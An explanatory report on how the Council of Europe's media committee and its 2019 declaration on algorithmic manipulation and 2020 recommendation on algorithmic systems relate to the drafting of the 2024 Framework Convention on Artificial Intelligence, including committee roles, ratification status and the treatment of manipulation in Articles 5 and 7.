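# The Council of Europe's media committee (CDMSI) and the making of the AI Framework Convention

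## The committees, their texts and the legal force of each

The Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) is a committee of government representatives at the Council of Europe. It oversaw two of the organisation's early texts on algorithms, a 2019 declaration on manipulation and a 2020 recommendation on human rights. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), not the CDMSI, negotiated the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used. The CAI's predecessor, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), did the preparatory work.

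### The Council of Europe and its committees

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. Ten states founded it in London in 1949, and it now has 46 members, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that bind its members. It can advise them or draw up treaties that each can choose whether to join.

The Committee of Ministers decides whether to adopt the texts that the CDMSI, CAHAI and the CAI prepare. It set up all three under Article 17 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), which allows it to create "advisory and technical committees". The Statute gives each member state one seat and one vote on the Committee of Ministers, and the seat belongs to the state's foreign minister. In practice the ministers' deputies do much of the voting, and the Committee adopted both of the CDMSI's texts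 at deputies' meetings.

Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), a steering committee plans and steers work in a whole policy field, while an ad hoc committee has a more focused task. Both answer directly to the Committee of Ministers, and each member government names a representative to them, in principle someone of the highest possible rank in the field. Their subordinate bodies have specific, limited tasks. Members of these bodies can be independent experts, officials from all or some of the member states, or a mixture, and many of these bodies are called a "committee of experts".

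The CDMSI is a steering committee. According to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) and expert committees*, it covers freedom of expression, media, internet governance and other information society issues, and also oversees the work on personal data protection. CAHAI and the CAI were ad hoc committees. A committee of experts under the CDMSI, abbreviated MSI-AUT, wrote the declaration and the recommendation. It dealt with the human rights side of automated data processing and AI.

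### What a declaration, a recommendation and a treaty oblige a state to do

A declaration puts a shared concern of the Committee of Ministers on record but creates no new obligations for states. In the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), for example, the ministers draw attention to a threat, encourage member states to address it and underline the role of the media. They cite no article of the Statute as a legal basis and do not ask for reports back.

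A recommendation is also non-binding, but it has a legal basis in the Statute. Article 15.b allows the Committee of Ministers to address recommendations to governments and to ask what they have done about them. A government may decline to follow a recommendation, but it may have to explain itself to the others. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020), or Rec(2020)1, cites Article 15.b in its first line. Its last request is that governments regularly review the measures they have taken and report on them, both at home and within the Committee of Ministers.

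Both texts contain sentences with "must" or "shall", which can be misleading out of context. These sentences mostly restate duties that member states already have under the European Convention on Human Rights. The binding force comes from that convention, and a state that used an algorithm to violate someone's rights would breach it even if Rec(2020)1 did not exist.

A treaty, which the Council of Europe usually calls a convention, can create new legal duties, but only for those that join it. Signature signals an intention to join. Ratification, which typically needs the national parliament's approval, is the consent to be bound. The duties start only once the treaty has entered into force, which requires a minimum number of ratifications that varies by treaty.

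A recommendation is harder to adopt than a convention, even though it has less legal force. On the Statute's wording, a recommendation needs the unanimous support of those voting, plus a majority of all the members. For a convention, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, two thirds of the votes are enough if they also represent at least half of the member states. The difference makes more sense given that a recommendation goes out to every government at once, whereas a government that dislikes a convention can choose not to ratify it.

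The Framework Convention comes with an official commentary on its articles, the Council of Europe's *Rapport explicatif de la Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). This explanatory report helps show what the negotiators meant, but it states at the start that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

### How the CDMSI's two texts came about

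The starting point was an expert study of December 2017, DGI(2017)12, on the human rights dimensions of automated data processing and possible ways of regulating it. According to a later Council of Europe leaflet, the study concluded that the growing use of algorithmic systems could affect all human rights. This finding was broad for a media committee, which probably helps explain why the texts that followed deal with courts, policing and welfare as well as news and social media.

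MSI-AUT produced its first version of the recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation on human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2018), on 12 November 2018. The Committee of Ministers adopted the declaration on 13 February 2019. The draft and the declaration contain nearly the same passage about systems that seek the optimum solution within parameters set by their developers and that, at scale, "prioritise certain values over others". A shorter form of the passage remains in Rec(2020)1.

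The declaration consists of nine paragraphs of analysis followed by a list of appeals. It is about how machine learning tools can influence what people feel, think and do, sometimes without their noticing. The ministers ask governments to take this seriously at senior level, to consider protections that go beyond data protection law, and to review the rules for elections.

Rec(2020)1 is much longer and more practical. It contains a preamble, nine requests to governments, and an appendix of guidelines. One part of the appendix describes which systems the guidelines cover and why those systems matter for human rights. Two other parts deal with the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies. The guidelines cover every stage of a system's life, from the first proposal to the evaluation of its effects.

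The recommendation changed considerably before it was adopted. In the first draft, MSI-AUT wanted states to guarantee a "right to obfuscation", which would let people deliberately feed confusing or misleading information to systems that collect data about them. It also wanted a right to abstain from computational experimentation and a rule that relevant technology developed with public money should be open source. In later versions, the general principles begin with the more conventional matters of how states make laws, how often they review systems and what the public knows. The adopted text no longer makes obfuscation a free-standing right, but treats it as a legitimate way for people to control their own data, within limits set by law.

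During the revision, in August 2019, the digital rights organisation Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation submitted joint comments (Access Now, *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver*, 2019). Among other things, they asked for explicit treatment of freedom of assembly, and the experts' final version lists it among the rights at stake. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) attended MSI-AUT's meetings as an observer. After the adoption, ECNL (2020) reported that most of its suggestions were included in the text, but it would have liked a more explicit duty to consult civil society when states draft laws and when they assess a system's impact.

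MSI-AUT finished on 4 November 2019. The final version of its text, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, had a new opening part on scope, which defined algorithmic systems and set a threshold for when states and companies have duties. The experts wrote that many uses of algorithms have too little potential to harm an individual to trigger any such duties. They used the term "significant human rights impact" for effects on individuals or whole groups that do trigger such duties.

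The CDMSI then sent the draft to its government delegations on 5 November, asked for comments by 24 November and planned to discuss it at its plenary meeting of 3 to 5 December. One reply came from the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. That committee's scientific expert, Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino, had attended all of MSI-AUT's meetings. In the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019), dated 21 November, the data protection committee welcomed the draft but listed objections. It thought, for instance, that AI had so many applications that states might need to consult sector by sector. It also pointed out that the draft required human rights impact assessments only for high-risk systems, which was narrower than what the modernised Convention 108 already requires of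 those who process personal data.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation on 8 April 2020. Set side by side, the three versions show where the text moved.

| Point | First draft, November 2018 | Experts' final draft, November 2019 | Adopted text, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties arise | No general threshold | Only for a "significant human rights impact" | Whenever a system has the potential for an adverse impact on human rights |
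| Whom states should consult on laws | All relevant stakeholders | Stakeholders and affected parties | The same, "including at sector level where appropriate" |
| Refusing a system | Possible, if the potential harms are too grave | Risk management should require it where there is a high risk of irreversible damage, or where opacity makes human control impractical | The same grounds, but now as a request addressed to member states themselves |

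The addition about sectors closely follows the data protection committee's point, so it seems safe to link the two. The removal of the threshold is harder to trace. The committee had complained about similar wording in a passage on consent, because it could suggest that companies need not offer people a choice about their data unless the impact is "significant". Dropping the definition fits that complaint, but the committee had not asked for it, and the published versions do not show which delegation did.

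Other objections had no visible effect. The data protection committee had argued that the lack of an opt-out makes rights harder to protect but does not by itself increase the impact. The adopted text still gives the lack of an opt-out as an example of higher risk. Someone also removed the word "meaningful" from many passages, usually replacing it with "effective" or "full", though this may only reflect a drafter's taste. Overall, the governments' round did not weaken the text on the points in the table, and it somewhat strengthened the experts' text on the threshold and on refusal.

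### The other line of work: from CAHAI to the treaty

The Council of Europe began a more ambitious project before Rec(2020)1 was ready. On 11 September 2019, the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI to study whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what it might contain. At that point, MSI-AUT still had almost eight weeks of drafting left, and the recommendation's adoption was seven months away.

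The media committee's work overlapped with CAHAI's for a while, and some of the same people were involved in both. By May 2020 ECNL, the observer from MSI-AUT, was sitting in CAHAI on behalf of the Conference of International NGOs. Yet the preamble of Rec(2020)1 does not mention CAHAI or a possible treaty.

CAHAI delivered its feasibility study in December 2020, and the ministers' deputies took note of it the following year, according to the Council of Europe's *Points forts 2021*. CAHAI's last product, a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, reached the Committee of Ministers when its mandate ended in December 2021. The CAI took over in January 2022. It held its first plenary meeting in Rome in April 2022 and its eighth in December 2023, according to a Council of Europe timeline (2024). The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened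 for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Ten parties signed that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Where the treaty stands

The Framework Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The most recent signatory was Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories at that point. On 2 December, the list of recent signatures on the front page of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office showed no newer signature of the convention.

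Fifteen of the signatories are among the Council of Europe's 46 member states. The others are the EU and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name, so all fifteen come from the 19 members outside the EU. Of those 19, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but no one else has done so. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, a condition Wahl also sets out in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

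According to Eunews, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the last necessary ratification. Even if four governments ratified before the end of December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027. Until it enters into force, the treaty binds nobody, including the EU. The declaration and Rec(2020)1 never needed ratification and remain the Committee of Ministers' advice to all 46 members.

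## What the CDMSI could do in the treaty committees, and how the work was divided

The CDMSI could send representatives to meetings of CAHAI and the CAI, where they could speak but not vote. The Council of Europe calls a body with this status a "participant". The Committee of Ministers sets out each committee's tasks, and who may attend its meetings, in a document called its terms of reference. The CAI's terms, in the Council of Europe's *Programme and Budget 2022-2025* (2021), give three kinds of status.

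| Status | Who had it in the CAI | Vote | Who pays for travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Governments of the member states | One per state | The Council of Europe, for one representative per state |
| Participant | Other Council of Europe bodies, the EU, observer states such as Japan and the United States, international organisations such as the OECD | None | Council of Europe bodies use their own administrative budgets, and the others cover their own costs |
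| Observer | Israel, internet companies, civil society and professional organisations | None | They cover their own costs |

The labels are confusing. Japan and the United States are observer states of the Council of Europe as a whole, which made them participants, not observers, in the CAI.

Since neither participants nor observers vote, the main difference between them is how they join. A civil society organisation normally has to apply for observer status, and a member state can object. The CDMSI did not have to go through this process. In April 2026, at the first meeting of the CAI's successor, Turkey objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate's application, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The other governments could not agree on whether to refer the dispute to the Committee of Ministers, so the application had to wait.

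The CDMSI's lack of a vote probably mattered less than it might seem, because the committee consists of government representatives, and the same governments each had a vote in CAHAI and the CAI. If a government liked something in Rec(2020)1, its own delegate could argue for it. But the CDMSI could not insist on anything as a committee.

### How the CDMSI got its seat

The CDMSI's terms of reference for 2020–2021, in the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)*, list CAHAI as a participant, and its terms for 2022–2025 list the CAI. These entries let the AI committees attend the CDMSI's meetings but do not give the CDMSI a right to attend theirs.

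The CDMSI's own access to CAHAI and the CAI came from a general clause. CAHAI's terms, in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), admit "committees and other bodies" of the Council of Europe that do related work, and the CAI's terms have almost the same wording. Neither document names another intergovernmental committee, although both name the European Audiovisual Observatory and Eurimages, the Council of Europe's film fund. The clause was enough in practice, since *CAHAI Composition* (Council of Europe, April 2021) lists the CDMSI as one of 24 Council of Europe bodies among the 129 states and organisations in CAHAI.

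### From consulting other committees to guiding them

The Committee of Ministers told CAHAI to take into account existing Council of Europe standards and the work of the organisation's other bodies, and to "co-ordinate and consult" with other intergovernmental committees working on AI. CAHAI was therefore supposed to consider texts such as Rec(2020)1, which gave the recommendation a clear way to influence its work. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), CAHAI's secretariat was preparing an overview of AI projects across the organisation in January 2021, to find sectors where nobody was active and to avoid duplicating work.

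The CAI, by contrast, had to produce a legal instrument by 15 November 2023 and give other committees working on AI "guidance in conformity with the legal framework under development". So the treaty committee was now also meant to influence the others, and a committee that wrote about AI in 2022 or 2023 could expect guidance based on a treaty that did not exist yet. The reversal was only partial, because the CAI still had to build on existing standards and consult widely.

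Some committees had an explicit role in the treaty work. The Gender Equality Commission, a steering committee like the CDMSI, had to "contribute to the work on a possible legal framework" for AI. It also had to develop a possible separate instrument on AI and equality with the anti-discrimination committee, in close cooperation with the CAI, if a prior study supported the idea.

The CDMSI's terms for the same years contain no such task. But they include taking part in standard-setting within its area of expertise, so it could have contributed without a special instruction. It's hard to know whether the omission was deliberate. The reason may be that the CDMSI had already finished its general text on algorithms, while the work on equality was still ahead.

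Instead, the Council of Europe asked the CDMSI for more specific products for 2022–2025, including guidance on online disinformation, guidelines on AI tools for journalists, guidance on transparency in content moderation, and a study on how digital voice assistants affect human rights. The CDMSI also had to follow how governments implemented its earlier non-binding texts, which would include Rec(2020)1. This division of work fits the CAI's mandate, which called for general principles that apply across all sectors, possibly with additional instruments for particular sectors.

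In its guidelines on journalism, for example, the CDMSI left the definition of an AI system to the CAI. It asked a committee of seven government representatives and six independent experts to draft the guidelines by the end of 2023, and adopted them that November as the *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in journalism*. They use the definition from the CAI's working draft of the treaty, which the CAI had not yet settled, and the CDMSI promised to follow later changes. Four years earlier, by contrast, MSI-AUT had written its own definition of algorithmic systems for Rec(2020)1.

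### What the CDMSI's representatives said and submitted

There is little public record of what the CDMSI did with its seat. Thomas Schneider, then the CDMSI's chair, represented it at CAHAI's first plenary meeting in November 2019. He was also a Swiss ambassador and deputy director of Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) lists him twice, once for Switzerland and once for the CDMSI. Krista Oinonen, a Finnish official, also appears twice, once for Finland and once for the Steering Committee for Human Rights.

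Representatives of the other committees spoke after a presentation on the Council of Europe's AI work. The meeting's published summary, the *Abriged Meeting Report* (Council of Europe, 2019), does not record what they said. CAHAI also elected Schneider to its bureau, the small group that prepares a committee's work, and asked for written contributions by 16 December.

The CDMSI met on 3–5 December, before this deadline. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting* (2019), the committee discussed CAHAI's plans with CAHAI's secretariat and agreed that Schneider would be the liaison between the two committees. The minutes mention no written contribution to CAHAI. The CDMSI also approved the draft of Rec(2020)1 "with some minor adjustments". The minutes don't specify these adjustments, so they don't show who removed the threshold of a "significant human rights impact" from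 the experts' draft.

A year later, CAHAI's feasibility study was almost ready. The CDMSI "took note" that CAHAI would discuss the draft in December 2020, according to the minutes, the Council of Europe's *18th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2020). The minutes show no sign of comments on the study, but they do refer to comments the CDMSI had made on another draft, a recommendation on profiling that the data protection committee was revising.

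The minutes of June 2024, the Council of Europe's *25th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2024), show a similar contrast. The culture committee was planning a convention on the co-production of television drama, and CDMSI members wanted timely and thorough consultation on the draft. On the AI treaty, which the Committee of Ministers had adopted a month earlier, they heard a presentation and discussed how it fits with other instruments and how governments might implement it. The CDMSI did sometimes ask for a say in other committees' work, and its minutes recorded this when it happened, so it is somewhat more informative that they mention no comments on the AI texts.

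CAHAI did much of its work in smaller groups, and one of them, the policy development group, drafted the feasibility study. The CDMSI does not appear among the Council of Europe bodies at the group's meetings in October 2020 and January 2021. The co-chairs' *Progress Report* from June 2021 (Teves and Turbek, 2021) lists representatives of the Gender Equality Commission, the committee on democracy and governance, and several other bodies, but again none for the CDMSI. Schneider belonged to the group, but as the member for Switzerland.

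The CDMSI may still have had influence. Schneider could have raised its concerns while speaking for Switzerland, and he later chaired the CAI during the treaty negotiations. He had chaired the meeting that approved Rec(2020)1, so he probably knew it better than most of the other participants. But a chair usually has to seek compromise among governments, which limits how far they can promote one committee's text. The three sets of CDMSI minutes also don't cover 2022 and 2023, when most of the negotiations took place, so the committee may have contributed then.

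Other people also moved between the two lines of work. MSI-AUT held its last meeting in September 2019, two weeks after the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019), Jan Kleijssen, the director in charge of information society matters, told the experts that their recommendation would contribute to the organisation's broader work on AI. The experts offered to keep helping, including with CAHAI.

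At least in the policy group, though, the overlap was mostly among MSI-AUT's guests, not its members. Four people attended both MSI-AUT's last meeting and the policy group's meeting of January 2021 as representatives of outside organisations or other bodies:

- Francesca Fanucci of ECNL
- Alessandro Mantelero, the data protection committee's expert
- Didier Schretter of the Conference of International NGOs
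- David Reichel of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

None of MSI-AUT's 13 members was at the January meeting. One of them, Jorge Cancio, worked at the same Swiss office as Schneider, so the text could also have been passed on through that office. Among the staff, Kleijssen provided continuity. He spoke at MSI-AUT's last meeting, then helped to chair CAHAI's first plenary until it had elected a chair, and then spoke at the CDMSI's meeting in December 2019.

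### Why CAHAI wanted a binding text

CAHAI's reasons for preferring a treaty are clearest in the policy group's discussion of the draft feasibility study on 15 and 16 October 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), the group thought some existing instruments were relevant to AI but might not be tailored to it or provide safeguards. The group was judging binding and non-binding instruments in general, not Rec(2020)1 in particular. The complaint about tailoring applies less to Rec(2020)1, since MSI-AUT wrote it specifically for algorithmic systems, and its main weakness was that no government had to follow it.

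Not all the delegates wanted a treaty at first. Some argued that the study's introduction should leave all options open, while others replied that only listing options would give CAHAI no guidance. Supporters of non-binding texts said these help governments draft their own laws and can be a first step towards binding national rules. Some members also pointed out that any regulation restricts people's freedom, so the group should say more precisely where existing standards fall short.

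Those who favoured a convention wanted a common foundation for all aspects of AI, which more detailed standards could supplement. They also liked that a convention can include countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States and Japan. A recommendation such as Rec(2020)1 is addressed only to member states. They considered existing treaties insufficient too. Convention 108, for instance, is very relevant to AI but doesn't cover all of it.

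The group settled on a binding framework convention combined with non-binding instruments for areas that need extra guidance. It thought this combination would also make it easier to keep up with changes in the technology. CAHAI adopted the study unanimously in December 2020.

Rec(2020)1 fit this plan poorly. The plan kept non-binding texts mainly as supplements for particular fields, but Rec(2020)1 is a general text that covers fields from policing to social media. A treaty with general principles would do much of the same job with more legal force. The journalism guidelines fit the plan much better because they deal with one field.

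### What paragraph 7 of the explanatory report can prove

The clearest official link between the CDMSI's texts and the treaty is a list in the explanatory report. In paragraph 7, the Council of Europe (2024) names seven items that the negotiators took into account:

- the 2019 declaration
- the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI
- Rec(2020)1
- a group of resolutions and recommendations from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly
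- UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI
- the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, from October 2023
- the EU's AI Act

The 2019 declaration comes first, but the list is chronological, so its position doesn't indicate its importance. Paragraph 8 adds three political declarations that "inspired" the negotiations, including the one from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Neither paragraph links any item to a particular article of the treaty, though elsewhere the commentary credits the OECD with the treaty's definition of an AI system.

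A text's inclusion on a list like this is weak evidence that it influenced the negotiators. They probably knew the text but may have taken nothing from it. The listed texts also vary widely, from a short declaration on manipulation to a detailed EU law.

Similar wording is better evidence, especially if the phrase is unusual or if several ideas appear together in the same order. But these texts have common sources. If Rec(2020)1 and the treaty both contain provisions on transparency or accountability, the idea may in both cases have come from the OECD, data protection law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

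The strongest evidence of influence is a documented proposal, such as a written comment or a statement in the minutes, that asks for a specific change which then appears in the next draft. One example is the data protection committee's point about consulting sector by sector, which appears in Rec(2020)1. The minutes of the CDMSI, CAHAI and the policy group discussed above contain no such proposal from the CDMSI for the treaty, so the case for its influence has to rest on paragraph 7, the people who worked on both sides, and a comparison of the texts.

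### The arrangement since 2026

In 2026, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over from the CAI and held its first meeting in Strasbourg on 15–17 April. It is a steering committee like the CDMSI, whereas CAHAI and the CAI were ad hoc committees. The Director General of Human Rights and Rule of Law, Gianluca Esposito, described the CDNET as the custodian of the Framework Convention and encouraged work towards ratification. The committee had yet to decide whether to deal only with AI or with other new technologies too.

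CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as its chair and Schneider as vice-chair. Schneider has also been its representative to the CDMSI since April 2026. He had earlier represented the CDMSI in CAHAI in 2019, and the CDMSI appointed him as its contact for the CAI in June 2024. CDNET also sends representatives to several other committees, including those on education, children's rights and crime. An internal coordination group collects AI initiatives from across the organisation, and CDNET will use these in its study of trends in the use of AI.

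The boundary between CDNET and the CDMSI is not entirely clear. The interests of CDNET's members included AI companions and online hate speech, and the CDMSI had already helped prepare a legal instrument on hate speech in 2020–2021. The CDMSI's four-year terms ended in December 2025, when the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2025) still described the committee's field in the same way as in earlier years.

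Within this field, the CDMSI has kept working on AI. By June 2024 it had a new committee of experts, MSI-AI, to write a guidance note on the implications of generative AI for freedom of expression. A year later, the draft note and a draft recommendation on online safety were open for public consultation, according to the Council of Europe's *27th Plenary Meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2025). The note is much narrower than Rec(2020)1 because it covers only generative AI and freedom of expression.

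## Manipulation and the freedom to form opinions

The Framework Convention only partly takes up the 2019 declaration's concern about manipulation. It protects people's ability to form opinions freely, but it neither defines nor prohibits manipulation. Between the two texts, CAHAI at first went further than the declaration and suggested a possible ban, then left the most specific questions to other instruments.

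### The argument of the 2019 declaration

The Council of Europe's ministers begin their declaration with the personal data that people give away in return for small conveniences. Few people know how much their everyday devices collect. Computers can use this data to infer intimate details that people never disclosed. Whoever holds the data can then sort people into categories and micro-target them, which means sending them different messages based on their profiles.

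The ministers write that machine learning tools can increasingly influence emotions and thoughts and change what a person was going to do, "sometimes subliminally". Companies could use this to sell things, but the ministers also worry about its influence on social and political behaviour. They are particularly concerned about people who may not know the risks, such as children and people who face language barriers.

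Finally, the ministers say that very personalised persuasion may affect people's "cognitive autonomy". They don't define the term, but from the context it means the ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. They argue that human rights, democracy and the rule of law all depend on seeing people as equal and independent moral agents. On this view, an election could be free of fraud and still fail to express voters' own views if someone else had shaped their thinking.

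The evidence is the weakest part of the argument. Inferring that someone is anxious is much easier than changing their vote, and the ministers concede that the effects "remain underexplored". Panagopoulou (2025) points out that traditional campaigns manipulate voters too, so the argument depends on personalisation and scale making the problem considerably worse.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

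The ministers did not ask for a ban on persuasion. They encouraged governments to start public debates on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. They also suggested three marks of manipulation, any of which might be enough:

- The influence is subliminal.
- It exploits existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people think.
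- It encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a person's decisions.

These marks are more useful as a starting point for debate than as a legal test. The second would cover a lot of ordinary advertising, such as a shop's warning that only two items are left. The third is hard to apply because any successful persuasion changes a decision. The first is narrower, but it could miss a message that a voter reads carefully without knowing a system chose it to match their fears.

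The ministers also wanted governments to ensure effective legal guarantees against such interference. They asked governments to consider safeguards beyond data protection law, partly because these systems shape the environment in which both users and non-users make decisions.

On elections, they wanted voters to have comparable levels of information from across the political spectrum and to know about "political redlining", where a campaign contacts only the people it is most likely to influence. *Algorithmic processes risk being used to manipulate social and political behaviours* (2019), the Council of Europe's announcement of the declaration, singled out micro-targeting as a technique of concern.

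### What Rec(2020)1 kept

MSI-AUT kept the concern about manipulation in the Council of Europe's Rec(2020)1 but gave it less space. The recommendation lists "highly personalised manipulation" among the risks of tracking people at scale. Under it, governments should make the public aware that algorithmic systems can manipulate, exploit or deceive, and should explicitly prohibit experiments "designed to produce deceptive or exploitative effects". Companies should follow the same standards on awareness and experiments, even where their government has not passed a law.

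The ban on experiments is the firmest rule on manipulation in either of the CDMSI's texts, but it is narrow. It would probably apply to a social media company that tested which headlines keep anxious users online the longest, if the company meant to exploit their anxiety. But using the winning headlines every day after the test would not clearly count as an experiment.

The chapter on states' obligations does not repeat the three marks or the request about election rules. It calls for public debate on which public services algorithms should not decide, but not on where persuasion ends. Since the same experts wrote both texts, the concern almost certainly carried over from one to the other. They may not have developed it further because the declaration already covered it.

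### CAHAI's possible ban and its retreat

CAHAI's first major product, the *Feasibility Study* (2020), went further than both earlier texts. CAHAI named "AI-enabled covert manipulation of individuals" as an example of a possible red line, meaning a use that states might ban or suspend. Its other examples were tracking systems that risk leading to mass surveillance or social scoring. Even under a ban, CAHAI accepted exceptional uses that were set out in law, necessary in a democratic society and proportionate.

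CAHAI also proposed a right to be excluded from AI-enabled manipulation, profiling and predictions, even when a system uses no personal data. This right would be hard to use against covert manipulation, because people can't opt out of something they don't know about. An opt-out also suggests that manipulating people who don't opt out is acceptable.

On elections, CAHAI acknowledged that propaganda is not new but argued that AI increases its scale and reach and lets campaigners quickly improve their methods. It worried that illegal micro-targeting, fake accounts and deep fakes (realistic but fabricated images, videos or recordings) could undermine the autonomy voters need to make a meaningful choice.

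The evidence that CAHAI took these ideas from the declaration is mixed. The Council of Europe's study cites the declaration, so its drafters knew of it, but the passage they quote is about democratic oversight and economic power, not manipulation. CAHAI credits its list of principles, which includes human autonomy, to its own discussions and a report by two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who had reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics. The strongest evidence of the declaration's influence is the extension to non-personal data, which matches the ministers' request for protection beyond data protection law. But this is only moderate evidence, because CAHAI had also noticed the gap when it reviewed Convention 108.

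A year later, CAHAI was more cautious. Its final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), recommended that a treaty consider how AI shapes public opinion, but said that "more sectoral instruments" could deal with micro-targeting, profiling and deep fakes in elections. This fits CAHAI's general plan of a broad treaty with more detailed texts for particular fields.

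CAHAI no longer listed covert manipulation among its examples of possible bans, although it still listed certain biometric systems and social scoring. It gave no reason for dropping it, and the examples were not a complete list. Its list of minimum safeguards also left out the right to be excluded from manipulation.

CAHAI did keep the freedom to form and hold opinions, and it wanted all parties to have equal access to democratic processes. The second point resembles the declaration's request about elections. But the paper never mentions the declaration, and both ideas are common in human rights and election law, so the evidence of influence is weak here.

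### How "manipulation" disappeared from Article 5

The word was still in the CAI's draft of 18 December 2023, prepared for the third and final reading (Council of Europe, 2023). Article 5(2) of this draft would have protected people's ability to reach decisions free from "undue" influence or manipulation. These words were in square brackets because the negotiators had not agreed on them. An alternative, also in brackets, referred to "harmful and malicious external" influence, which could have narrowed the clause to hostile outsiders.

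The bracketed text is the closest known match to the declaration's wording, since both connect manipulation with independent decisions. This is moderate evidence that the declaration influenced the draft, but the draft cites no source. The drafters may also have used the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act as a model, since it included a ban on some subliminal and exploitative uses of AI.

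In the adopted treaty, Article 5(2) instead calls for measures that "seek to protect" people's ability to freely form opinions. Article 7, which was Article 6 in the draft, calls for measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Both articles bind the governments that join, but neither specifies which techniques are unacceptable.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives some idea of what the negotiators meant by Article 5. They thought democracy depends on people having agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence over decisions made on their behalf. Agency in this sense is close to the idea of cognitive autonomy in the declaration.

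But the report's examples of protective measures for the public sector deal with cybersecurity against malicious foreign interference in elections, and with misinformation and disinformation. Later guidance has a similar emphasis. The Council of Europe's AI handbook, *Relevant human rights and principles*, quotes the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, describing voters burdened by "misleading, manipulative and false information".

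Disinformation and manipulation overlap, but disinformation concerns whether a message is true, while manipulation concerns how it influences the person who receives it. If a campaign sends a true story about a burglary only to people it knows are afraid of crime, the story is not disinformation, but targeting them with it could still be manipulation.

The commentary on Article 7 is closer to the declaration. It describes autonomy as the ability to make choices, including without coercion, and says people need control over how AI affects their lives. The article itself doesn't mention manipulation, but the negotiators thought a reference to autonomy was particularly appropriate because AI systems can imitate and manipulate.

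According to paragraph 48 of the report, Article 5 is not meant to change any existing human rights standard, including the standards on freedom of expression that apply to political advertising. A government can still pass new rules on campaigning, but Article 5 does not allow it to restrict speech more than those standards already do.

The evidence that the declaration influenced the adopted text is fairly weak. The negotiators took the declaration into account, according to paragraph 7 of the report, and both texts refer to forming opinions. But this is ordinary human rights language, and CAHAI had used it too. The commentary on Article 7 is slightly better evidence because it brings together dignity, autonomy and manipulation, as the declaration does. But CAHAI's feasibility study had already connected these ideas, so the influence may have been indirect.

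### Example: a campaign that targets voters' fears

Suppose a political party buys data on what people read and shop for, and uses it to infer which voters are anxious or lonely. It then uses a language model to write each of them a message suited to that weakness. Every statement in the messages is true, but the voters don't know why they received them or that their neighbours received different ones.

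The party's campaign is fairly clearly manipulation under the declaration. It exploits existing vulnerabilities, the second mark, and probably also encroaches on voters' independent decision-making. It is less clear whether the influence is subliminal, since voters can see the message but not the reason for it. If the party contacts only those it expects to sway, it is also engaging in political redlining. The ministers would expect the government to have legal guarantees against such a campaign, but a voter cannot enforce the declaration if the government has none.

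If the treaty is in force and the voter's country has ratified it, the government must have measures that seek to protect people's freedom to form opinions and that respect autonomy. It may be able to rely on its existing election and data protection laws, because the Council of Europe's commentary allows governments to keep existing measures instead of adopting new ones. Some of these measures can be non-binding guidance. Articles 5 and 7 do not settle whether a political party may exploit a voter's anxiety, and governments have some choice in how they apply the treaty to private organisations.

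Another article, on transparency, could lead a government to require labels on AI-generated messages. Voters would then know that a machine wrote the text, which would help somewhat, but they still wouldn't know that the machine had chosen the argument because they are lonely.

The treaty would be more useful if the messages were false or if a foreign government had organised the campaign. These cases match the examples in the commentary, so a government that had done nothing about them would find it harder to argue that it had met its obligations.

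### Should the treaty have gone further?

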